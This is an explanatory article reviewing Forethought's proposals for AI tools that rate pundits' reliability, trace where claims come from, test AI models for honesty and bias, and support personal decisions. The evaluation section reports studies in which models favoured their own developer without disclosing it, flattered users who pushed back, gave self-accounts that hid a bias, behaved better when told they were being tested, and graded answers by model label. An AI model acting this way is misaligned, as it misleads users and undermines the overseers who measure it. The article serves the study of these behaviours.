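Once ratings matter, people will try to improve them with little effort. Forethought mainly worries that speakers will become boring or delete statements that have aged badly. A commentator whose 100 real predictions were 60% accurate could add 100 trivial ones at 98% and raise the total to 79%. Forethought proposes counter-metrics, which are extra measures of who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. The tracker would need its own archive to detect deletions. It would also have to distinguish quiet removals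 from honest corrections, or it would penalize people for admitting mistakes.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the software checks and how thoroughly. Checking 1,000 claims at 3,000 tokens each would use 3 million tokens, which would cost $30 to $300 at the prices Forethought assumes for good models. Many readers could use the same assessment.

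It may be harder to get people to trust the ratings. Unreliable speakers will have a reason to discredit the tracker and perhaps to set up rival trackers that rate them favorably. Forethought therefore thinks that outsiders must be able to audit the method, and perhaps the individual verdicts. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to spend enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. This would presumably also help people who want to build a misleading tracker.

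People with poor ratings may also sue. Forethought suggests using a highly transparent method and making clear that the site only reports what the method produces. This seems likely to protect an overall score better than the individual verdicts used to calculate it, because "scored 62% under our published method" describes a calculation, while "broke her promise on housing" is a factual statement about a person and may be false. A tracker that was 95% accurate would still publish 20,000 wrong verdicts if it covered 400 claims from each of 1,000 people.

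The legal risk also depends on the country. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In England, a publisher who defends a statement as true has to prove that it is. A quick way to contest verdicts would help in both countries, as long as the publisher acts on well-founded complaints.

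Some of these problems are smaller if the ratings stay private. Preseen, a start-up that builds AI forecasters, is trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which pundits to use in its forecasts, according to the Hindustan Times. Preseen doesn't need to persuade the public that its scores are fair, and it has a reason to fix bad scores because they should make its forecasts worse. It could also learn something from a pundit who is reliably wrong.

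The Hindustan Times gives no results for the pundit scoring and says it is unclear whether such refinements explain the success of AI forecasters. One developer spent under 150 hours building the bot that won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen had come third in the previous contest, but it missed the top five this time. Preseen's placings don't show whether the pundit scores helped.

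Forethought also suggests organisations as early users, since a company could track whose internal predictions are worth listening to. Another option is to sell assessments of companies' statements to investors. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar returned to the idea in Forethought's podcast episode *AI for Civilizational Sanity* (15 April 2026). They discuss what AI-powered reliability tracking could look like, whether language models are now good enough to start building tools that improve public discourse, and a "Sensible Revolution" in which such tools go from individual products to background infrastructure. Preseen's scores would be an example of such infrastructure, because people who read the forecasts don't need to see them.

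### Following a claim back

A politician who repeats a wrong figure from an official report has made a different mistake from one who invented the figure, and a reliability tracker needs the figure's origin to tell the two apart. Provenance tracing, in turn, needs reliability scores to assess the sources it finds. Forethought expects that the other December tools could eventually become parts of provenance tracing.

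Suppose a newspaper article states that half of office workers now use AI every day. The article links to a consultancy's report, which cites a software company's survey. The company asked 400 of its own customers, and half had used AI in the previous month.

The software would first split the article into separate claims and tag each with its context, whether it is new or comes from elsewhere, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion. It would then follow the article's citations, and those in the cited works, to build a tree. At each link it could compare the claim with the source. In this example, it would find that "customers" had become "office workers" and "in the previous month" had become "every day".

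Many texts cite no sources, so the software would also have to infer likely origins. If an unusual figure appears in a press release on Monday and in an article that doesn't credit a source on Wednesday, the press release is a likely source, though both may have copied a third document. Forethought would have the software treat these connections as probabilities.

Tracing the source of an AI's answer is easy if the model looked up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Otherwise, tracing may require the developer's cooperation. Forethought would treat answers without sources as weak evidence, which might push developers to make their systems easier to check.

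Public databases would store the results, keep a history of changes, and let people endorse or object to each link. Readers could open the full tree or a one-screen "trust digest" explaining why a claim seems reliable or disputed.

### Passing trust along the links

Forethought wants the software to calculate a reliability score from the sources at each level, allowing for conflicts of interest. It doesn't give a formula, but a simple one would multiply the probabilities for each level. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the survey is sound and a 90% chance that each of the two links reports it accurately. The chance that the newspaper's claim has sound support is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, though the claim might be true even without that support.

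Now suppose another newspaper makes the same claim, again through two links. If the two chains were independent, the chance that at least one was sound would be 1 − (1 − 0.648)², or 88%. But if both lead back to the same survey, the chance is 0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.81)²), or 77%. With ten newspapers, the first method gives more than 99.99%, while the second cannot exceed the 80% for the survey itself. Software that ignored shared origins would therefore overstate the support for a claim that many newspapers repeat.

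Researchers worked on this before today's language models. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) describes a system for a simplified form of intelligence analysis, in which several automated agents reach conclusions along different paths. The system passes confidence from sources to conclusions and accounts for how diverse the sources are. It draws on truth-maintenance algorithms, which record what each conclusion depends on. If the software company withdrew its survey, such a record would show at once which articles had lost their support.

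Circular citation is an extreme case of repetition. Suppose page A cites page B, B cites C, and C cites A. If each page's trust score equals that of the page it cites, all three can score 0.1 or all three can score 0.9 without breaking the rule. A program can find the loop by following the links until it returns to a page it has already visited. It can then treat the loop as one source and count only the evidence from outside it, if there is any.

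Forethought also wants to detect "citation cartels", groups that cite each other to look more credible. These are harder to identify because a small, honest research field may have much the same citation pattern. Software that penalised dense mutual citation could mark down good work on obscure subjects.

*A Full Epistemic Stack* instead proposes sharing the record of who cites what and leaving judgements of trust to the applications that use it, so that those judgements can suit different people and questions. It argues that some earlier tools failed to scale because they were too rigid about assigning explicit probabilities. Forethought acknowledges that credibility is more subjective than citations, which are largely objective. Sharing the citation record first seems sensible, because people who disagree about a newspaper's reliability can still agree on which survey it cited.

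### Errors along the chain

Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to provenance tracing, but warns that errors could build up when language models work on the output of other language models. If a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting every link right in a ten-link chain. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to judge each link correctly about 99.5% of the time.

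In practice, errors probably aren't independent. A model that misses the word "may" in one paper is likely to miss it in the next, so its mistakes will tend to cluster in certain chains, and more than 60% of chains may be entirely correct. But a second model is less useful as a checker if both models tend to miss the same things. If the checker catches 80% of the first model's mistakes and adds none of its own, accuracy on each link rises from 95% to 99%, and all ten links are correct about 90% of the time. If it catches only 40%, all ten are correct about 74% of the time.

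*A Full Epistemic Stack* also relies on checking, sometimes by an adversary, to limit the harm from invented sources. X's main AI note writer already checks whether a cited page supports a note, but that covers only one link. The 89% agreement between dschnurr's two graders was on a different task and doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that 99.5% is a demanding standard for anything that requires interpretation.

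The number of links to check also grows quickly with each level of sources. If every source rests on three others, going back four levels means checking 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 links. At 95% accuracy, about six would be wrong. At 3,000 tokens a link and Forethought's assumed prices, checking one claim would cost between $3.60 and $36. Later readers could reuse the stored results for widely cited works, but they would also inherit any mistakes, so it is important to be able to object to a single link.

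The full system would be hard to develop gradually. Forethought thinks it makes most sense at a large scale, so early builders would get little feedback on whether their design works. Forethought recommends starting with parts that are useful alone, such as a tool that splits text into tagged claims, or an index that records what each claim in Wikipedia or a large collection of research papers is based on. Builders could also test rules for the trust digest by comparing the results with experts' judgements. A narrower project would check how accurately the abstracts of scientific papers describe their results. Each check would involve only one link within one document, so errors couldn't build up along a chain of links.

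## December 2025: tests of honesty and bias in AI systems

The tools described so far use language models to write notes, grade pundits and follow citations, so they will be biased if the models are. The remaining December sketch therefore proposes testing the models themselves, using what Forethought calls "epistemic virtue evals" (short for evaluations). These would measure whether an AI system is calibrated, clear, precise and unbiased, and whether it flatters or manipulates people. Regular public rankings would present the results in a form journalists could use.

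The sketch responds to a conflict of interest. AI companies may earn more by keeping people engaged than by helping them, and people tend to enjoy being agreed with. Later, companies may have reasons to shift users' opinions subtly, as advertisers do. Forethought thinks better models may largely fix plain factual errors, but slanted answers are harder for users to notice.

### Flip tests for loyalty to the maker

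A flip test changes one detail that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes. To test loyalty, Forethought would swap the organisation, ideology or client attached to a position and look for a consistent bias towards the model's maker.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests in *Value Leakage*. In one, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years, and only the company's name varies.

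Suppose a tester asks this 200 times with rivals' names, and half the answers are below 30%. With the maker's name, 130 of 200 answers, or 65%, are below 30%, which favours the maker. If a share *s* of the answers about the maker always falls below 30% because of bias and the rest are unaffected, then *s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) = 0.65, so *s* is 30%. With samples of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so measuring a small bias takes many repetitions.

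The tester can also estimate how often the model hides the bias. Here about 60 of the 200 answers are biased. If only 25 of the answers that favour the maker mention a conflict of interest, at least 35 biased answers don't, and the number is higher if some of those 25 were unbiased.

Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user named Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. A model could reasonably take an investor's question to be about the named company, so Betley and colleagues also asked whether *any* company would reach artificial general intelligence using language models. In this version, a company was only tagged in a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were still more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and their written reasoning mostly didn't mention it.

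Forethought suggests no separate method for measuring manipulation, but another test comes close to doing so. A user with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer, and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a user who checked the citation would find nothing wrong.

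Betley and colleagues describe the company biases as small. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking. A model that shows no bias may just have no preference between the companies.

Flip tests can reveal preferences unrelated to the model's developer. In one test, a user promised to donate to a good cause if an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, fell on one side of a threshold. About 80% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were biased towards the donation, compared with 16% of those from GPT-5.6. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet.

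Results can also depend on which version of a model is tested. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, a 2025 paper on word associations, found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all linked their own names with positive words when tested through their public websites. GPT-4o's results differed through the developer interface, perhaps because it had less information there about which model it was. Testers who want to know how a model behaves for the public should therefore test the public version.

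### Flip tests for flattery

Forethought's test for flattery, or "sycophancy", checks whether a model's answer changes when a different answer would please the user. For example, a model might judge the same quarrel between flatmates twice, with a different flatmate asking each time. The model is sycophantic if it sides with whoever asks.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. The model answers a question, the user pushes back, and the model answers again. Models sometimes change their answers without any pushback, so a control conversation leaves out the user's pushback. If a model changes 30% of its answers after pushback and 8% in the control, the effect of pushback is 22 percentage points.

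On 240 moral questions, the effect depended heavily on what the user said:

| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. Score tables in *SWAY* (2026) show a similar problem. On one dataset, Claude Opus was nearly as sycophantic as Llama when the user expressed a view as a firm imperative (0.505 vs. 0.532), but far less sycophantic when the user expressed it as a question (0.003 vs. 0.199).

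An average can also understate the effect in the cases that matter most. Claude Sonnet 5's average effect was 25.5 points, but it rose to 91.7 on the ten questions where the model's own answers were most evenly divided. People seeking advice on a hard decision are likely to ask that sort of question.

Some changes of answer are corrections rather than flattery. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic questions, which have known answers. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would treat the two alike, so Huang and Zhang recommend reporting several measures for each model.

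### Clarity, thoroughness and pedantic mode

Forethought's remaining measures concern how a model expresses itself. Calibration tests would score its stated probabilities. A clarity test would penalise hedging that obscures the model's position, and reward short summaries with citations that readers can follow. "There is a 70% chance of rain" is uncertain but clear, while "rain can't be excluded" commits the speaker to almost nothing.

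What counts as thorough depends on the task. A search should return many varied results, while a summary should cover representative points fairly and let the reader ask for more. A tester could ask experts to list ten points that a good answer needs, set a length limit, and count how many of those points the model includes.

"Pedantic mode" is a setting that makes a model avoid statements that are even ambiguously misleading. To test it, software would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, given the question, and check each one against sources. Suppose a 70-year-old asks about a drug and the model replies, "Studies show it is safe for most patients." A careful reader could take this to mean that more than one study exists, that the studies examined safety, that most participants had no serious side effects, and that the drug is probably safe for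 someone aged 70. If the only studies were two trials in people under 65, the last claim has no support, and the answer scores three out of four. The model could instead say, "Two trials found no serious side effects in most patients under 65."

Pedantic mode penalises a model for any false reading its claims allow, which is stricter than Forethought's suggestion of averaging over the plausible readings of politicians' vague claims. The test would also need to measure thoroughness, because otherwise a model that makes two safe claims and omits eight important ones would get a perfect score.

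Google DeepMind researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that users may find extra context unhelpful or pedantic, and that long explanations can create misplaced confidence simply by being there. The optional mode Forethought proposes would limit the annoyance, but the people who most need careful wording may not switch it on.

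### Political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

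The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Anthropic ran its own models with their standing instructions, which by then asked for political even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no such instructions. The test also used single requests, mainly about American politics.

Using a Claude model as the grader raises an obvious concern about bias. GPT-5 agreed with it on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude grader and GPT-5 differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a neutral reply that didn't do what the user had asked. Agreement between graders doesn't rule out a shared bias, and AI graders can be biased. When Betley and colleagues had Claude Code choose the best of four mathematical answers, it picked the one labelled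 Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. The same model had written all four answers and the labels were random, so without bias each label would have won about 25% of the time. Testers should at least hide model names from the grader.

Even-handedness is also compatible with flattery. A model that told conservatives and progressives what each wanted to hear, with equal skill, could get a high score. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show that this is a practical problem. They gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ, and compared the answers with those of real voters:

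| How the person asking identifies themselves | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 70–77% |
| As a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| As a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When a user gave no identity, the models still guessed 75% of the time that the user wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left-leaning result is real but partly reflects the model's guess about who is asking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier audits in which measured leanings also varied with topic, wording and news framing. A conservative user can therefore learn little from a single score about the answers they will get.

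### Whether published scores would change anything

Forethought expects the tests to help in three ways: developers can train models on what they can measure, public warnings can discourage manipulation, and users can choose better systems.

The evidence on training is mixed. Anthropic trains Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, but this training began in early 2024, well before the public comparison, so the ranking can't have prompted it. Anthropic also tests even-handedness before each launch, and later reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

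Flattery has been more persistent in Google's models, according to *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026). On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and the more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, while the generation between them did worse. Both scores are close to the minimum, though, which left little room for improvement.

Some biases may be hard for developers to remove through training. Training usually rewards one answer at a time, but a single estimate, such as 28% for the AI bubble, doesn't look biased. The bias appears only across many answers, and nobody knows the correct figure. A developer could reward a model for giving matching answers to both versions of a question, but the model might learn to give the same bland estimate every time.

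Public warnings seem more promising when outsiders run the tests. In its own reports, Anthropic describes recent Claude models as largely honest, yet Betley and colleagues found undisclosed bias in the same models. They also found a partial remedy for users. Telling Claude Code to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed its bias towards certain labels, but OpenAI's Codex needed a stricter instruction that named the permitted columns.

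Forethought concedes that most people probably won't look up the scores, and it aims the rankings at journalists and other influential people. Journalists do report such scores; Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), for example, listed the models' even-handedness percentages on the day the results came out. But this kind of coverage tends to give each model a single number, which Huang and Zhang warn against.

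Marchal and colleagues want the public to set minimum standards instead, such as how much factual error is acceptable in a system that works unsupervised in medicine or law. If every model is too biased for the job, a minimum standard can exclude them all, while a ranking would still put one first. People would first have to agree on the standard, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

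### Models that learn the test

When developers train an AI system to score well on a test, its score may improve without the underlying behaviour improving, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time.

The recent history of honesty tests supports this. Researchers used to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model admitted to using it. Newer models often ignore the hints, so researchers now learn less from these tests. Betley and colleagues changed the design and found undisclosed influences in every leading model they tested, so results from the older tests are not good evidence that the problem has mostly gone.

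Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. Adding a note that the giraffe question and others like it were part of an evaluation reduced the bias on average. Tests that resemble ordinary use should therefore give more realistic results.

Changing the methods makes scores harder to compare over time, so a tester could keep one fixed set of questions and add a new, secret set each year. If a model's flattery effect were 2 points on the familiar questions and 12 on equally difficult new ones, most of its apparent improvement would be limited to the familiar questions. Huang and Zhang did something similar on a small scale, with 80 new questions and reworded pushback, and again found that the models ranked differently under the two kinds of pushback.

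### Trust in the underlying models

In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader asked whether people would trust the models behind these tools not to be subtly biased. An author agreed that this was important and might hold back some applications. The author expected to find out partly by trying, and to fix problems by updating models or changing their instructions. The reply linked to Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics*, a summary of the December set, and called epistemic virtue evals potentially foundational for other tools.

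The reader was not fully persuaded. Half the public might think a perfectly fair model was biased to the left, and the other half might think it was biased to the right. The reader suggested building a separate model for these projects and publishing all its training data.

Open data would let outsiders look for slanted sources, but it wouldn't show how the finished model behaves, so the flip tests would still be needed. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to provide an audit trail for their conclusions and state what would prove them wrong. That could help sceptical readers too, but Claude's reasoning in the giraffe test shows that a model's account of itself can be false.

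The reader's objection also applies to the tests, since a political camp that distrusts the model may also distrust whoever grades it. One answer would be to borrow from community notes and have people who usually disagree choose the questions and check a sample of the grades. Perfect agreement is unlikely, but if both camps accept a particular flip test as fair, each will find the result harder to dismiss.

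## January 2026: tools for personal decisions

The January tools are about what people do, from choosing a video to signing a contract, while the December tools deal with what people read and whom they believe. Forethought argues that people decide less well than they could because learning takes effort, information is hard to gather, and pressure leads to choices that don't reflect their considered values. For example, someone might sign a contract without reading the fine print, or a government might adopt a policy without working out how it will change incentives. Forethought hopes in particular that reducing such mistakes would help humanity avoid the major risks from AI.

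The "angels-on-the-shoulder" are meant to help people make decisions they still approve of on reflection. Forethought admits that people can approve of decisions that are bad for the world, but leans towards thinking that it's better overall if people decide well by their own standards. That seems plausible for careless mistakes but less convincing when interests conflict, since a fraudster with better briefings would probably defraud more people. An executive at an AI company might reflect carefully and still choose to race a rival. The tools would change that choice only if it came from haste or ignorance.

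### How a feed could learn what users endorse

Most social media feeds favour whatever is likely to get clicks and viewing time. An aligned recommender system would look for content that is engaging now and that the user is still glad of weeks later. It would gather items from many sources, paying for access where necessary, and rate them using their content and other people's reviews. It would then estimate what this user endorses from several kinds of evidence:

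- ratings that the user gives a few days after seeing an item
- behaviour, including whether an item led to others the user valued or to an hour of empty scrolling
- occasions when the user would rather have done chores or taken a nap
- occasional interviews about what the user wants from the feed

Delayed ratings are closest to the goal, but few people will supply many. Behaviour is plentiful, but it doesn't distinguish interest from compulsion. Forethought suggests using a small number of ratings and interviews to train a model that predicts endorsement from behaviour. It gives no formula, but a simple one would multiply the chance that the user watches an item by the chance that they are later glad they did:

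| Invented example | Watches it | Glad later, if watched | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political rows | 90% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Woodworking | 40% | 80% | 0.32 |
| Lectures on tax law | 5% | 95% | 0.05 |

Multiplying the scores for viewing and later ratings puts woodworking first. Viewing alone would put the rows first, and later ratings alone would put the lectures first, though the user would hardly ever watch them.

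Ten ratings of each kind of video would be enough to tell 20% from 80%, but not 50% from 65%. The user also can't rate what the feed never shows. Forethought recognises that a good system needs data on long-term preferences, and that collecting the data may require a good system.

### Experiments with feeds

Interviews seem to help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Some then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and kinds of post. Others wrote a second description using written instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed and 29% preferred the feed from their first description. Of those given written instructions, 33% preferred the second feed and 28% preferred the first. The interview also raised the share of posts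 people approved of from 50% to 56%.

Many who preferred the original feed found the new one too narrow or repetitive. Participants judged the posts soon after describing their feeds, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have endorsed weeks later.

People can also steer a recommender while they use it. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), participants rated their satisfaction with a film recommender at 5.7 when they could tell it what they wanted in plain language, and at 4.9 when they had only ordinary filters. They didn't report significantly more effort when using plain language.

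But people rarely use such controls unless something prompts them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks brief questions during viewing, such as whether the user wants more videos like this one. It then inserts and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to influence YouTube's own algorithm. Over ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to start any changes themselves. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the other group. Content that users wanted made up 49.3% of the Compass users' feeds and 20.3% of the other group's.

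That difference is large, but it comes from 15 people at a university and it narrowed during the study. Participants also mostly asked for particular topics and seldom set preferences about pace or compulsive use, which matter more for doom-scrolling.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that reordered feeds by criteria researchers chose. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either to keep their usual feeds or to get one of five altered versions over six months, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides. The altered feeds slightly reduced political hostility compared with the usual ones, but they had no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms. Feeds that are better by someone else's standard may therefore do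 little for users, though the experiment didn't test feeds based on users' own considered preferences.

### Who would pay for a better feed

In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith objects that the main problem is economic. He once built a recommender for a job site using a simple method that matched people who had viewed the same jobs. He argues that it worked well because the employers who paid for the site wanted good matches as much as the job seekers did. A dating app, by contrast, loses paying subscribers when they find a partner. A social media company that made its users happier might likewise lose viewing time and advertising revenue.

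Forethought acknowledges the conflict and proposes building add-ons that filter existing feeds, or new platforms, and relying on users to prefer them on reflection. Griffith expects platforms to block add-ons that cost them money. His own story suggests that the conflict can arise even on a well-aligned site. His recommendation page cost his employer thousands of dollars a day by drawing visitors away from the search page that earned the revenue.

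Platforms may sometimes lose little by adopting the sketch. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on a workshop of industry and academic experts, concludes that asking users what they want to see can increase retention. A platform might therefore adopt some of the sketch willingly, but it has less reason to adopt the part that tells users to go for a walk, since that would take them off the platform.

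### Learning, briefing and reflection

A personalised learning system would help someone master a subject or keep up with it. It would ask about their purpose and timetable, test what they know, map the topics they need and build a curriculum. It might then offer a short lesson in a spare moment, or put one in their news feed, and revise the plan as they progress. It could also suggest a course after noticing that they were repeatedly confused at work. Forethought thinks each part is possible in principle but that building a reliable system would take a lot of work. Builders could start with a database of good teaching materials or a tool that adapts an existing course.

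Deep briefing would prepare someone for a decision such as whether to move a company's office. The software would ask what matters to them and search their emails and other records. It would look at similar past decisions, work out who has a stake in this one, generate options and test them for weaknesses. The user would get a short brief with confidence levels and could expand any point, or change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Forethought wants people to keep making the decisions, partly because handing too many to AI could gradually disempower humanity.

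Reflection scaffolding is for decisions where more facts won't help much. An AI coach would let the user do most of the talking and occasionally ask a question or challenge something that seemed wrong. It might separate what someone wants from what they think they ought to want, then suggest a small experiment, such as working from a new city for a week before accepting a job there. It would refer anyone in a mental health crisis to expert help.

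Trials of ordinary chatbots give some indirect evidence on such coaching. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, but their well-being had improved no more than the control group's. Giving the model personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved later well-being, though still not beyond the control group's.

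These reports may overstate the AI's influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. People who say they followed a chatbot's advice may often have been inclined to do the same anyway.

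A coach that people like could also replace conversations with friends. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Afterwards, those using a model with no personal information, or one that remembered earlier conversations, felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose model was given a survey about them didn't show the same decline in comfort with asking friends and experts. Everyone in the trial used AI, so the trial can't establish that AI caused the decline, but a builder should check for this effect as well as measuring satisfaction.

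### Guardian angels

A guardian angel would run all the time across email, chat, documents and the phone, whereas the other tools mostly run on request or at a quiet moment. It would step in before a likely mistake, such as when a manager is about to send a colleague the message "If you can't do this job, I'll find someone who can" at 11 p.m.

1. The software takes in the context. This is the manager's fourth message in ten minutes, and the two have a meeting in the morning.
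2. Risk detectors look for common problems, such as harm to a relationship, a breach of privacy or a legal danger. Others look for a "hot state", such as tiredness or anger, in which people decide badly.
3. The software chooses how strongly to respond. It could do nothing, show a faint mark, ask a question or give an explicit warning. If the user has agreed, it could alert someone they trust.

Here it might ask what the manager wants to happen at the meeting, and offer to rewrite the message or hold it until morning.

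A rough calculation shows why accuracy matters. Suppose a regretted email takes two hours to put right, warnings prevent one in four of the regretted emails they flag, and each warning takes half a minute to deal with. A warning then saves time on average if the chance of regret is above 1 in 60. If the user regrets one email in 400, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 1 warning in 26 will be right, so the tool saves time even though most warnings are wrong. If the user starts ignoring them, so that they prevent only one in ten of the regretted emails they flag, the required chance rises to 1 in 24 and the tool wastes more time than it saves.

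Forethought suggests starting with errors such as expensive trades at finance firms. This makes sense because more serious mistakes justify more false alarms. Forethought expects the full version of the tool to be a major software project, and perhaps expensive to run. It also proposes a simpler "heated-email guard" for Gmail or Outlook.

Detecting a hot state isn't enough to predict regret, since a person may remain glad they sent an angry message or regret an evening they wasted while calm. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which tries to predict regretted social media sessions from context and wearable sensors, describes regret as a comparison between what happened and what could have happened. It also cites evidence that people regret actions more in the short term and inaction more in the long term. A guardian angel evaluated by its users' regrets a week later could therefore make them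 too cautious.

### Whether ordinary assistants are enough

Existing AI tools can already do much of this work. A coding agent with access to a company's files can write a decision brief, and an email assistant can soften an angry draft. Forethought argues that dedicated tools could have better interfaces, learn from expert coaches and analysts, gather context more easily and measure whether users approve later. It also acknowledges that they may turn out no better than chatbots, in which case the best strategy would be to persuade chatbot companies to improve their products.

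Research on financial advice shows what a dedicated tool might add. According to MIT Sloan, chatbots relied on rules of thumb and told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. More detailed prompts produced better advice. Stanford GSB reports that the quality of advice varied substantially with how users wrote their prompts. A briefing tool could ask about savings before answering, but an ordinary chatbot could do the same, so this advantage may not last. A tool's record of which advice people still endorsed a year later would be harder to copy.

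Another objection is that many jobs don't reward better reasoning. An analyst who finds a flaw in the boss's favourite plan may do worse than one who endorses the plan. Forethought suggests finance, law and healthcare as early markets because organisations there want to avoid damaging mistakes. That incentive is strongest when the organisation itself suffers the harm. When an AI company takes a reckless risk, much of the harm would fall on others. Forethought also worries that decision-makers in governments and AI companies may be among those least willing to use a reflection tool.

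Some people don't want this kind of help. In *Forethought on AI for wisdom*, a thread on the Second Renaissance forum, one participant called such tools "AI nag-ware" and preferred to reflect alone or talk to trusted people. They were still open to a trial, because they had ended up using other technologies they first hated. Forethought recognises that guardian angels can seem paternalistic and suggests presenting them as a way of "catching silly mistakes". But someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake. It would be better to let users choose the categories and turn off each kind of warning.

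### Recognising a fallen angel

Forethought wants its tools to inform people and help them make real choices. It calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels", and these could share nearly all their code with the tools it wants. Barua and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could use their feed-steering method on someone else's behalf, such as a parent for a child or an adult for an elderly parent. The same method would let a controlling partner shape what someone sees.

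The tools also raise privacy problems. A guardian angel may read keystrokes, private messages and calendars, and a reflection coach may keep a psychological profile and watch the user's face. Forethought proposes encrypting the profile, storing it locally and keeping other data on the device where possible. But the strongest models usually run in data centres, so users may have to choose between better advice and more privacy. People who write to them may have no say in whether the software reads their messages. On a work computer, the "trusted party" that receives alerts could be the employer.

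Users can check some things themselves, such as who set the tool's goals, whether it explains its warnings and whether they can switch it off without losing their data. Whether they like the tool is a poor test of whether it serves them well. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Compared with a neutral AI, a flattering one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to consult AI and their willingness to consult friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood explained much of the shift.

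Delayed approval is a better test, but a tool that gradually changes its user's values could pass it too. Users could write down what they want before they start, then turn the tool off in randomly chosen weeks and check how well their use of time matched those goals. Subtle bias, like that in Claude's advice about job offers, would still be hard for one person to detect, so users would also need outside testers.

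## February 2026: forecasts, scenarios and open-source intelligence

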